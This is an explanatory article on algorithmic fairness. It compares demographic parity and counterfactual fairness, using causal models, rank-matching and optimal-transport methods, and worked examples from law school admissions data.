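# Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity, and how maximum mean discrepancy measures the gap between groups

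## Predictors, sensitive attributes and causal models

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of statistics and machine learning that deals with predictions about people, such as credit scores, estimates of reoffending, and forecasts of how an applicant will do at a school. Researchers have proposed many formal criteria for when such predictions are fair to different racial groups, or to men and women. Two of the best known are demographic parity and counterfactual fairness. A predictor satisfies demographic parity if its outputs have the same distribution in every group. It satisfies counterfactual fairness if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group.

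Anyone who has the predictions and the group labels can check demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness concerns what the prediction for a person would have been in circumstances that never occurred, so checking it requires a causal model. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two probability distributions. Its most direct use here is to compare a predictor's outputs in two groups. How much we can learn from it about counterfactual fairness depends on the causal model.

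### The law school example

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), the paper that proposed the criterion, uses a prediction problem from US law schools. A school knows an applicant's score on the entrance test (the LSAT), college grades, race and sex, and wants to predict the applicant's first-year average grade.

The data come from a study that the Law School Admission Council ran from 1991 to 1996. It covered over 27,000 students, about 70% of everyone who entered a US law school in 1991, according to *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015). Fairness researchers use smaller versions, such as the one Kusner and colleagues used, which had 21,790 students from 163 schools. LSAT scores in the data run from 11 to 48, and first-year grades are given as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the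 average. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) reports that 88.2% of the sample is white, 6% is African-American and 44% is female.

These records are old but remain a common test case, and *Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory* (2024) used them. They cover only students who enrolled, so a model fitted to them describes applicants in general only if rejected applicants resemble the students who got in.

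Five symbols are enough to describe the problem:

- *A* is the sensitive attribute, here race or sex. Most formulas take it to be 0 or 1.
- *X* stands for the other observed features, here the LSAT score and college grades.
- *U* stands for background variables: causes that nobody recorded and that the observed variables do not influence. A student's knowledge on entering law school could be one.
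- *Y* is the outcome, the grade the student actually gets.
- *Ŷ* is the predictor, the rule that turns a person's data into a predicted grade.

The difference between *Y* and *Ŷ* matters because *Y* may itself result from unfair treatment, and a perfectly accurate predictor would then reproduce the unfairness. Kusner and colleagues suspected that all three scores in the data, including first-year grades, were affected by unfair treatment.

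### Why deleting the attribute fails

An obvious remedy, usually called fairness through unawareness, is to leave *A* out of the predictor's inputs. In the law school case, this means predicting from LSAT scores and college grades alone.

However, *X* carries information about *A*. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (2019) found that women in the law school data tend to have higher college grades than men but lower LSAT scores, so the two numbers together are a clue to a student's sex. The LSAT score alone is informative about race, since black students scored significantly lower than other groups in *Matching Code and Law* (2017). *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, had already described the general problem as "redundant encoding". In its example from online advertising, after months or years of recorded activity, deleting the field for a user's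 sex, or for the sex the user is interested in, almost certainly does not hide that user's sexual orientation. The encoding can affect decisions even if no one knows it exists. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds the example of a first name on a résumé.

Unawareness rules out explicit use of the attribute. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) acknowledges this benefit but judges the approach generally insufficient. Deleting every feature that correlates with *A* as well would leave nothing to predict from in the law school case. A test score presumably reflects both what a student knows and how that student's race or sex has affected the result. Separating the two is a causal problem that correlations alone do not solve.

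### Graphs, equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that describes how each observed variable comes about. Each equation takes as inputs some of the other observed variables, called the parents, and some background variables. The model also includes a probability distribution for the background variables, which is where all the randomness comes from. One of the law school equations that Kusner and colleagues used is

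LSAT = *b* + *w*<sub>R</sub> · race + *w*<sub>S</sub> · sex + *ε*

where *b* and the two weights are numbers estimated from data, and *ε* is a background variable that stands for everything else that affects the score. On paper this is an ordinary regression. What makes it structural, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain, is an added commitment about what would happen if someone changed one of the inputs.

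A causal graph records which variables enter which equations and leaves out the formulas. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each input to the variable it helps produce. The graphs here are acyclic, so following the arrows never leads back to the start. The descendants of *A* are the variables that one can reach from *A* by following arrows forward. All other variables are non-descendants. (Wang and colleagues count *A* among its own descendants, which is convenient here, since *A* should not pass for a variable that *A* leaves untouched.)

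In another of their law school models, Kusner and colleagues drew arrows from race, sex and an unobserved variable called knowledge to each of LSAT, college grades and first-year grades. All three scores are descendants of race and sex in this graph, but knowledge is not. By drawing no arrow from race to knowledge, the modeller assumes that race has no effect on what a student knows on arrival, even through the quality of earlier schools. A reader who doubts that would draw a different graph and reach different conclusions about which predictors are fair.

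An intervention on *A*, written do(*A* = *a*) in Pearl's notation, replaces the equation for *A* with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. It keeps the whole population and changes only *A* and the variables it affects, whereas selecting the people who already have *A* = *a* can also change the mix of background variables. Leaving the other equations unchanged is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can fail in practice, for instance when a treatment changes how people report their symptoms.

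One can reasonably ask what it would mean to set someone's race. Kusner and colleagues treat this intervention as shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be feasible alone, though they cannot all be made together.

### Computing a counterfactual

In a model with a single structural equation for the features, *X* = 2*A* + *U*, membership in group 1 adds two points to the score *X*, and *U* is everything else that affects it. If a person has *A* = 1 and *X* = 3, calculating what their score would have been in group 0 takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction.

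1. Infer *U* from the data. Since 3 = 2 · 1 + *U*, this person has *U* = 1.
2. Change *A*. Replace whatever produced *A* with the constant 0.
3. Recompute *X* with the same *U*. The score would have been 2 · 0 + 1 = 1.

Holding *U* fixed keeps the calculation about the same person. Someone else who scored 3 but belongs to group 0 has *U* = 3. The two people have the same score but different values of *U*, so comparing them does not show what would have happened to either of them in the other group.

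The same arithmetic shows another problem with unawareness. Suppose the outcome is *Y* = *U*, so *A* affects the score but not the outcome. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this structure with car insurance, in an example where aggressive drivers and members of one race both prefer red cars, but only aggression causes accidents. Let *A* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of *U*, and let *U* have mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear prediction of *Y* from *X* alone is then (*X* − 1)/2. Our person receives a prediction of 1, and would have received 0 in the other group. With both *X* and *A* available, the best linear prediction is *X* − 2*A*, which equals *U*, and the person receives 1 in either case. Deleting *A* makes this counterfactually fair predictor unfair, because the regression can no longer subtract the effect of *A* from the score. Including *A* is not always safe,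 however, because if *A* also influenced *Y*, the regression would use *A* to predict that influence as well.

Often the data do not determine *U* exactly. Suppose the record shows only whether 2*A* + *U* reached a pass mark of 2, with *U* following a standard normal distribution independent of *A*. A person in group 1 who passed must have *U* of at least 0, but would have needed *U* of at least 2 to pass in group 0. The first step now gives a distribution for *U* instead of a single value. About 5% of people with *U* of at least 0 also have *U* of at least 2, so the probability that this person would have passed in group 0 is about 5%.

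Kusner and colleagues did this for many students with the law school data. They fitted the model that includes the knowledge variable and used it to generate students with their observed race and sex. They then generated the students again with race or sex changed and compared the predicted grades. The predictor that ignored race and sex still gave different predictions when race changed, though the difference was smaller than for a predictor that used every feature. Changing sex made little difference, which they attributed to a very weak fitted link between sex and the two earlier scores. These results assume that the fitted model is true.

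### Three kinds of statement and the data that can test them

Most of this literature uses the framework of Judea Pearl, who sorts statements about cause and effect into three levels. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) briefly describes them. The table applies the levels to law school, with tutoring as the cause because a school can decide who gets it.

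| Level | Example | What can test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observational | Students who had tutoring got higher grades than those who did not. | A survey of students |
| Interventional | Average grades would rise if every student had tutoring. | A randomised experiment, or a survey plus assumptions about common causes |
| Counterfactual | This student, who had no tutoring, would have got a higher grade with it. | In general no data alone; the answer depends on an assumed structural model |

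The levels can disagree. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients' ages, *U*, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth, those with *U* of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if *U* is below 0.4 and on treatment 1 if *U* is below a slightly lower threshold, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. But 40% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, and only 30% if everyone got treatment 1. The records reverse the ranking because doctors gave the better treatment only to patients whom neither treatment could help.

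The same model also gives a counterfactual probability, the chance that a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover would have recovered under treatment 0. That patient's *U* lies between 0.3 and 0.8, and treatment 0 would have worked if *U* is below 0.4, so the probability is one in five. This number comes from the model's equations and is not in the records or a randomised trial.

Two causal models can agree on every observation and every experiment but give different counterfactuals. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) gives an example with two models of a drug trial. In both, average health is about 7.8 at dose 4 and about 9.7 at dose 6, with the same bell-shaped spread around the average. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 below average. In the first model, a patient's difference from the average is the same at every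 dose, so Alice would have scored about 6.9 at dose 6. In the second, the difference changes sign above dose 5, so she would have scored about 12.6. A trial can't distinguish the models because it can't give Alice both doses under the same conditions.

A different model can also produce the same distribution of scores in each group as the equation *X* = 2*A* + *U*. Suppose *U* is independent of *A* and distributed symmetrically around zero, and let *X* = *U* in group 0 and *X* = 2 − *U* in group 1. In this model, a person with *A* = 1 and *X* = 3 has *U* = −1 and would have scored −1 in group 0, whereas the original equation gives a score of 1.

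In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost all structural causal models, data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy do not determine statements at higher levels. Kusner and colleagues accept this limit for their own criterion, counterfactual fairness, and acknowledge that even after a causal model passes the available tests, its remaining counterfactual claims are conjecture.

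Experiments can still measure some counterfactual quantities. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) works out which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can sample directly. If patients first state which treatment they would choose and the experimenter then assigns one at random, the results show how treatment 0 works among people who would have chosen treatment 1, which is strictly a counterfactual quantity. But according to the paper's analysis, no experiment can measure the same person's outcomes under both treatments.

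Even the interventional level is hard to reach when the cause is race or sex, because nobody can assign these attributes at random. Experimenters can randomise the name on an application, which changes the race a reader perceives but not the applicant's schooling or test scores. An auditor can check a predictor in a similar way by running it twice on the same file, switching *A* and keeping *X* fixed. Every predictor that ignores *A* passes this check. But counterfactual fairness also depends on how *X* would have differed had *A* been different, and the auditor has to rely on the structural equations for that.

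## Demographic parity: equal prediction distributions across groups

A school that only admits or rejects applicants satisfies demographic parity if it admits the same share of every group. Writing *Ŷ* = 1 for admission, the condition is

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1).

The condition does not involve the outcome *Y*, so an auditor can check it before anyone knows how the students will do. When the two rates differ, people often report their ratio, called the disparate impact. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet (2020), in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, attribute the ratio's popularity to its interpretation in legislation.

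Many predictors output a score instead, such as a predicted grade. Mean parity then requires only that the average score is the same in every group, while demographic parity requires the same distribution of scores. Let *F*<sub>a</sub>(*t*), the cumulative distribution function of group *a*, be the share of the group with a score of *t* or less. Demographic parity holds if *F*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) = *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) for every *t*. For yes/no decisions, the average of *Ŷ* is the admission rate, so mean parity and demographic parity are equivalent.

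When predictions are scores, two groups can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose four people in group 0 score 45, 50, 60 and 65, and four in group 1 score 30, 50, 60 and 80. Both groups average 55, and with a pass mark of 55, half of each group passes. With a pass mark of 70, a quarter of group 1 passes and nobody in group 0 does. Only equal distributions guarantee equal pass rates at every pass mark, which matters when the people who build a predictor do not control how others will use its scores.

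*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen et al., 2020) measures violations by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest gap between *F*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) and *F*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) over all *t*. It is 0.25 in this example and zero under parity. MMD is another measure of the difference between the two distributions.

### Matching ranks

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) describes two simple ways to convert an existing predictor's scores into scores that satisfy parity, and tests them against counterfactual methods. Both conversions preserve the order of people within each group. The more general one has three steps.

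1. From the original scores, compute *F*<sub>a</sub> for each group, and *F* in the same way for the whole population.
2. For a person in group *a* with score *y*, look up the rank *F*<sub>a</sub>(*y*), the share of the person's own group who score no higher.
3. Replace *y* with the score that has the same rank in the whole population, *F*<sup>−1</sup>(*F*<sub>a</sub>(*y*)).

A woman at the 80th percentile of women thus receives the score at the 80th percentile of all applicants, as does a man at the 80th percentile of men. (The pseudocode that Rosenblatt and Witter printed inverts the wrong function, but their description in words matches this formula.)

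This works because ranks within a group are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed. For example, a tenth of each group ranks above 0.9. Converting ranks to scores with the same function *F*<sup>−1</sup> therefore gives every group the same distribution. The argument fails if many people have the same score, because their ranks bunch together. Chzhen and colleagues solve this by adding a tiny random number to each score to break ties.

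If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, Rosenblatt and Witter's other method needs only means and standard deviations:

new score = *μ* + *σ* · (*y* − *μ*<sub>a</sub>) / *σ*<sub>a</sub>

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the whole population, and *μ*<sub>a</sub> and *σ*<sub>a</sub> are those of the person's group. The fraction is the person's standardised score within that group. If the group distributions are not normal, the formula still equalises their means and standard deviations, but their shapes can still differ.

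Take two groups of equal size with normally distributed scores. The first has mean 60 and standard deviation 10, the second mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The overall mean is 55. The overall variance is the average variance within the groups, (100 + 25)/2 = 62.5, plus the variance between their means, 25. That makes 87.5, so the overall standard deviation is about 9.35. A score of 60 then becomes

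- 55 + 9.35 · (60 − 60)/10 = 55 in the first group, and
- 55 + 9.35 · (60 − 50)/5 ≈ 73.7 in the second.

Two people with the same original score end up almost 19 points apart, because one scored at their group's average and the other scored two standard deviations above theirs.

The quantile version gives slightly different scores here. Pooling two unequal normal groups does not produce a normal population. The median of this population is 53.3, so the first person's new score is 53.3. The second person was at the 97.7th percentile of their group and receives 76.9. Both methods satisfy parity exactly, but the distribution that the groups share differs between the methods.

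### The least costly change

Parity does not determine what the shared distribution should be. Giving everyone a score of 55 would also satisfy parity. A natural choice is the distribution that loses the least accuracy. Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues independently solved this problem for squared error in 2020.

The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average outcome among people in the same group with the same features *X*. Replacing it with any other prediction raises the mean squared error by exactly the average squared change in the predictions. The most accurate predictor that satisfies parity is therefore the one that makes this average squared change as small as possible.

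Suppose first that the target distribution is fixed. If two people in a group have scores of 40 and 60, and the new scores must be 50 and 70, keeping their order gives a total squared change of 10² + 10² = 200, while swapping it gives 30² + 10² = 1,000. For whole distributions too, matching ranks always gives the smallest average squared change needed to reach a given target. This smallest average is the squared Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport, the mathematical theory of the most efficient way to move mass from one distribution to another.

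It remains to choose the target. The pooled distribution, which Rosenblatt and Witter use, is generally not the cheapest. The best target minimises the average squared distance from the groups, weighted by their size, and is called a Wasserstein barycentre. For scores on a line, we get it by averaging the groups' scores at each rank:

new score = Σ<sub>b</sub> *p*<sub>b</sub> · *F*<sub>b</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*F*<sub>a</sub>(*y*))

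where *p*<sub>b</sub> is the share of the population in group *b*. With two groups, this means finding the person with the same rank in the other group and taking the weighted average of the two scores. In the example, a score of 60 in the first group is at the median, which is 50 in the second group, so the new score is 55. A score of 60 in the second group corresponds to 80 in the first, so the new score is 70. Both groups end up with mean 55 and standard deviation 7.5.

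| Method | 60 in the first group becomes | 60 in the second group becomes | Average squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantile map to the pooled distribution | 53.3 | 76.9 | about 37 |
| Normal formula | 55 | 73.7 | about 35 |
| Average of the groups at each rank | 55 | 70 | about 31 |

If the original scores were the best possible predictions, parity raises the mean squared error by at least 31 in this example. The minimum increase depends only on how far apart the groups' original predictions were. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) states that the error parity adds equals the unfairness of the unconstrained predictor, and uses this result as a basis for work on causal criteria.

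Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the rule with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the workforce, and a minority candidate's market salary is $40,000. The majority candidate with the same rank earns $50,000. Both should receive 0.2 · 40,000 + 0.8 · 50,000 = $48,000. Total payroll does not change, because four majority workers each lose $2,000 for every minority worker who gains $8,000.

The result assumes that the scores in each group have a density, which rules out ties, and a finite variance. The rule must also take each person's group as an input when it makes the prediction. If the original predictor is not the best possible one, the map still produces parity and moves that predictor's scores as little as possible, but it may not give the most accurate fair predictor. Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded outcome, which may itself reflect unfair treatment.

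In practice, the distributions have to be estimated, which requires people's features and groups but not their outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues proved that, for any original predictor, the expected KS distance after their procedure is at most 6/√(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of records used for this estimation from the smaller group. For *N* = 10,000, the bound is 0.06. They also tested the procedure on five datasets, training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest, and repeated this 30 times. The table shows their results for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

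| Predicted outcome | Sensitive attribute | Squared error, before → after | KS distance, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crime rate of US communities | Race | 0.020 → 0.033 | 0.45 → 0.08 |
| Law school grades | Race | 0.046 → 0.064 | 0.11 → 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey | Race | 0.055 → 0.070 | 0.55 → 0.03 |
| Grades in two Portuguese schools | Gender | 3.59 → 4.18 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
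| First-semester university grades | Gender | 1.31 → 1.49 | 0.10 → 0.01 |

The errors rose by 14% to 65%, but parity may not account for all of that. On the law school data, the two groups' predictions were already close, yet the error rose by 39%, so I suspect imperfect estimation accounts for much of the increase.

### When the predictor may not use the group

Laws or company policies may forbid a predictor from taking *A* as an input. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (Chzhen and Schreuder, 2020) shows how much harder this makes parity. Suppose the features have variance 1 in one group and 2 in the other, with different means. A separate linear formula for each group can easily equalise the distributions of predictions. But a single linear formula spreads predictions more widely in the second group unless all its weights are zero, so it can satisfy parity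 only by giving everyone the same score.

More complicated formulas can do better. Chzhen and Schreuder construct a family of them that in effect predict a person's group, by checking which group the person's features are more typical of, and then match ranks accordingly. These formulas treat people whose features are more common in the other group as if they belonged to it, so Chzhen and Schreuder consider them unsuitable for real use. A ban on using *A* can therefore make parity worse for atypical individuals.

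### Careless selection within a group

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork and colleagues accept that parity can be desirable but argue that it is not enough. Suppose a firm must interview 20 of 100 applicants from each of two groups, and it picks the best 20 from one group and 20 at random from the other. The interview rates are equal, but strong applicants in the second group can be passed over for weaker ones. If the firm then hires few of that group's interviewees, it can cite the results to justify discrimination. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and report that a variant apparently occurs at firms where audits count minority interviews but less care is taken over who gets them.

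Such selection need not be malicious. In another of their examples, the most talented students in one group go into engineering and the most talented in the other go into finance. An organisation that looks for finance backgrounds in both groups can satisfy parity while choosing the wrong people from the first group. Parity between two groups also does not imply parity between subsets of them. For example, an advertiser could show a product to the members of one group who are likely to want it and to the members of the other who are unlikely to want it.

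Dwork and colleagues answer their own objection to parity by adding a second condition. Given a measure of how similar two people are for the task, similar people in the same group must have similar chances of each outcome. Their procedure satisfies both conditions by matching members of one group to members of the other, while changing as little as possible, and then treating matched people similarly. They relax the similarity condition between groups because, they argue, if one group has had worse access to resources, its strongest members may be more comparable to the strongest members of the other group than to people with the same record.

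Rank matching follows the same reasoning and prevents random selection, because a person with a higher original score never ends up below someone from the same group with a lower one. However, it preserves any mistakes in the original order, such as when the scores reward a finance background in a group whose best students chose engineering. The second condition in *Fairness Through Awareness* could correct this, but only if someone supplies a good measure of similarity between people, which the paper describes as one of the most challenging parts of its approach. The objection therefore shows that parity is not a complete definition of fairness, but it doesn't rule out using parity as one condition among several.

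### Real differences in outcomes

The other main objection is that groups may differ in the outcome being predicted. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay a loan. A lender who predicted repayment perfectly and lent to everyone who would repay, and no one else, would violate parity. If the lender instead approves half of each group, at least 10% of decisions in each group must be wrong. Hardt, Price and Srebro make this argument in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), writing that parity "often cripples the utility that we might hope to achieve".

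They propose equality of opportunity as an alternative. It requires the same approval rate in each group among people with a good outcome, such as those who would repay. A perfect predictor always satisfies this. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) gives crime prediction as an example where parity looks especially inappropriate. Men and women commit crimes at very different rates, so a system required to predict future crime equally often for both would unfairly penalise women.

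The usual reply is that the outcomes in the data may not be the ones we care about. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) points out that it is hard even to define a good employee, and that the available labels are often noisy and sometimes reflect the personal beliefs of whoever recorded them. Unlike parity, equality of opportunity uses these labels, and *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* itself warns that doing so can perpetuate historical biases. Parity can also serve as a deliberate affirmative action policy, since it gives an advantage to a group that does worse on the observed features.

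Which side is right depends on why the recorded outcomes differ between groups. If managers have rated one group's work unfairly, predicting their ratings accurately is a poor goal, so the loss of accuracy under parity is not much of an objection. This defense of parity is much weaker when the outcome is well measured, such as whether a patient has a disease, because hiding a real difference in risk could deprive the higher-risk group of treatment. We cannot determine why the outcomes differ from the distribution of predictions alone.

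### Parity only in the tails, or only on average

Two papers from 2026 reduce the loss of accuracy by requiring less than full parity. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, consider decisions that depend only on high scores, such as which patients a hospital should monitor intensively. They fix a threshold and the share of each group that may score at or below it. The groups' score distributions must be identical above the threshold but can differ below it.

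The best predictor under this rule again uses ranks. In the example with means 60 and 50, suppose the threshold is 60 and the top quarter of each group exceeds it. People in the top quarter receive the average of the two groups' scores at their rank, as they would under full parity. Everyone else keeps their original score, capped at 60. The average squared change falls from 31 to about 19. But the quarter of the first group who originally scored between 60 and 66.7 now all score exactly 60, so the predictor no longer distinguishes between them.

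Le Nhat and colleagues also give a version that chooses the share above the threshold to minimise the error. They tested it on simulated data and three real datasets: 22,342 law students, 1,994 US communities and 20,640 Californian housing districts. The "sensitive" groups in the housing data were north and south. For each real dataset, they trained random forests of 200 trees and repeated the experiment 20 times. As they lowered the threshold, so that parity covered more of the scores, the error rose and the overall KS distance fell, which gives a range of compromises between the original predictor and full parity.

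*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) requires only mean parity and measures violations by DPVar, the variance of the average prediction across values of *A*. In the example, the group means of 60 and 50 give a DPVar of 25. Subtracting 5 points from every prediction in the first group and adding 5 to every prediction in the second achieves mean parity with the smallest possible average squared change, which is also 25.

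With two groups, the average prediction for each group is easy to compute. Petrulionyte and colleagues study attributes that consist of several continuous numbers, such as the demographic make-up of a town, where almost every value occurs only once. They train one neural network to predict the outcome and a second to estimate the first network's average prediction for each value of *A*. The first network minimises its squared error plus a penalty proportional to DPVar. They developed two training methods, FBO and ITD. FBO uses an exact formula for the gradient of this objective, while ITD computes the gradient by tracing how the second network responds as it trains.

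They compared these with four existing approaches on 21 datasets, using 11 random seeds for each. The sensitive attributes were ordinary features selected to make the task difficult, so the benchmark tests the algorithms but doesn't examine real cases of unfairness. They set three limits on DPVar and counted how often each method had the lowest error among those that met each limit. ITD did so most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the strictest and loosest limits and narrowly third at the middle one.

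A further test used real demographic data consisting of ten percentages that describe the race, age, birthplace and English proficiency of residents in 1,994 US communities. The task was to predict violent crime from 72 other features. Petrulionyte and colleagues compared FBO with GDP\*, their adaptation of an earlier method that smooths predictions over nearby values of *A*. When they gave DPVar twice the weight of squared error, FBO's squared error was 0.020 lower than GDP\*'s and its DPVar was 0.062 lower, on a scale where the crime rate has variance 1. FBO also had the better combined score in all five runs. With a weight of 10, FBO was better in four of the five runs, but ITD was worse than GDP\* in all five. Because the runs reused the same communities, Petrulionyte and colleagues do not treat the results as statistically conclusive.

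They also warn that the full distributions can differ even when DPVar is low. Shifting the two example groups to a common mean of 55 leaves their standard deviations at 10 and 5. With a pass mark of 65, about 16% of the first group would pass, but only 2.3% of the second.

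## Counterfactual fairness: the same prediction had the person's group been different

Demographic parity compares different people with one another. Counterfactual fairness compares the prediction a person receives with the one the same person would have received in another group. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every record *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*,

P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>A←a′</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

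for every prediction *y* and every value *a*′ that the attribute can take.

- *X* = *x* and *A* = *a*, after the bar, are the person's actual record. They are the same on both sides because they serve as evidence about who the person is.
- *U* stands for the background variables. The record narrows them down to one value or to a distribution.
- *Ŷ*<sub>A←a</sub>(*U*) is the prediction that results from setting *A* to *a* and recomputing everything that depends on it. Since *a* is the person's own group, the left side describes the prediction they actually get.
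- *Ŷ*<sub>A←a′</sub>(*U*) is the prediction in the other group. The person keeps the same *U*, but *X* takes whatever value it would have had there.

This formula is easy to get slightly wrong. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) prints it with *A* = *a*′ after the bar on the right, which compares two different people with the same features. In the model *X* = 2*A* + *U*, the predictor *Ŷ* = *U* gives two such people different predictions, yet neither person's prediction would change with their group. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) prints it with the same *x* given to the predictor on both sides, so that only *A* changes, though the paper's method does recompute *X*, as the original definition requires.

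The definition requires only that the two predictions have the same distribution, so a lender who tossed a separate coin in each scenario to decide would satisfy it, even though the two tosses could differ. Kusner and colleagues considered requiring the predictions to be equal with probability one, but kept the weaker version, which is equivalent whenever the predictor adds no randomness of its own.

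### Predicting from non-descendants

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to predict using only variables that *A* does not affect. Kusner and colleagues state as a lemma that *Ŷ* is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of non-descendants of *A*.

To prove it, take any non-descendant *W*. No path of arrows leads from *A* to *W*, so *A* does not appear in the equations for *W* or any of its causes. For each value of *U*, *W* is the same whether we set *A* to *a* or to *a*′, and so is any function of non-descendants, including *Ŷ*. Both sides of the definition condition on the same record of the person, so *U* has the same distribution on both sides, and so does *Ŷ*.

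Causes of *A* are also non-descendants. If a person's own race is the sensitive attribute, the lemma permits a predictor to use their mother's race. Kusner and colleagues respond that a modeller who finds this objectionable should count the mother's race as sensitive too. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, stresses that this is a value judgement and that the definition does not require it. (Silva is one of the four people who proposed the criterion.)

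Even a perfect predictor can violate counterfactual fairness when the true outcome is a descendant of *A*, as it often is. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a bank predicting who will default on a loan. Suppose people with jobs rarely default, and a person gets a job if they are qualified and the employer is not prejudiced against their group. A qualified person who met a prejudiced employer may default, but if they had belonged to the other group, they would have had a job and repaid the loan. Correctly predicting this person's default therefore violates counterfactual fairness. A perfect predictor always satisfies equality of opportunity, by contrast.

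### The red car example in numbers

In the car insurance example, let *U* be a driver's aggressiveness, with mean 1 and variance 1. The driver's group, *A*, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of *U*. The insurer observes the driver's taste for red cars, *X* = 2*A* + *U*, and wants to predict accident costs, *Y* = 3*U*.

Suppose the insurer predicts *Y* from *X* alone by least squares. The covariance of *X* and *Y* is 3. The variance of *X* is 4 · ¼ + 1 = 2, since *A* has variance ¼. The slope is therefore 3/2. Because *X* averages 2 and *Y* averages 3, the constant is 3 − 1.5 · 2 = 0, so the prediction is 1.5*X*.

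A driver with *U* = 1 has *X* = 3 in group 1 and *X* = 1 in group 0, so the prediction is 4.5 or 1.5 depending on the group. The true cost is 3 in both cases.

Given both *X* and *A*, least squares finds 3*X* − 6*A*, which equals 3(*X* − 2*A*) = 3*U* and so predicts *Y* without error. The same driver gets a prediction of 9 − 6 = 3 in group 1 and 3 − 0 = 3 in group 0.

The fair formula uses *A* and its descendant *X*, but the direct effect of *A* on the prediction cancels its effect through *X*. If the insurer couldn't use *A*, it would have to either overcharge the calm drivers of group 1 or ignore *X*, the only evidence of how anyone drives. Fairness can therefore require using the sensitive attribute.

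Ordinary regression on *X* and *A* happens to be fair here because *A* does not affect the outcome. Kusner and colleagues describe two situations where *A* does affect the outcome. In one, a university predicts graduates' success, and discrimination affects that success directly. In the other, a city predicts arrests. Segregated housing makes a person's neighbourhood *X* depend on race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. The table uses the same *X*, *A* and *U* with simple outcome equations for each case.

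| Situation | Outcome | Regression on *X* and *A* | Prediction for *U* = 1 in group 1 / group 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car insurance | 3*U* | 3*X* − 6*A* = 3*U* | 3 / 3 |
| Graduates' success | 3*U* + *A* | 3*X* − 5*A* = 3*U* + *A* | 4 / 3 |
| Arrests | 3*U* + *X* | 4*X* − 6*A* = 4*U* + 2*A* | 6 / 4 |

The remedy is to calculate *U* = *X* − 2*A* and then regress the outcome on *U* alone. The prediction becomes 3*U* + 0.5 for the graduates and 4*U* + 1 for the arrests, so a person with *U* = 1 gets 3.5 in the first case and 5 in the second, whatever their group. These predictions are less accurate, because they replace each person's group effect with the average over both groups.

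### Three levels of modelling

Real data do not come with a known equation for *U*. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to proceed, which need increasingly strong assumptions.

At level 1, the predictor uses only observed non-descendants of *A*. The modeller has to know which variables *A* affects, but not how. Often there are few or no such non-descendants. In the law school data, Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected every score, so they had no variables to use at level 1.

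At level 2, the modeller postulates unobserved causes and uses the data to infer them. In the law school example, the unobserved cause is a student's knowledge, *K*, which follows a standard normal distribution independent of race and sex. College grades and first-year grades are normally distributed around weighted sums of *K*, race and sex. The LSAT score follows a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on the same three variables. A student's record makes some values of *K* more plausible than others but does not determine *K* exactly.

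At level 3, the modeller assumes that each score is a deterministic function of its causes plus an error term. The error for a student's LSAT score, for example, is the score minus the average predicted from the student's race and sex. If that average is 34 and the student scores 37, the error is +3. The predictor uses the errors for the LSAT and college grades instead of the raw scores. This keeps more information than level 2, but it attributes every difference between group averages to race and sex.

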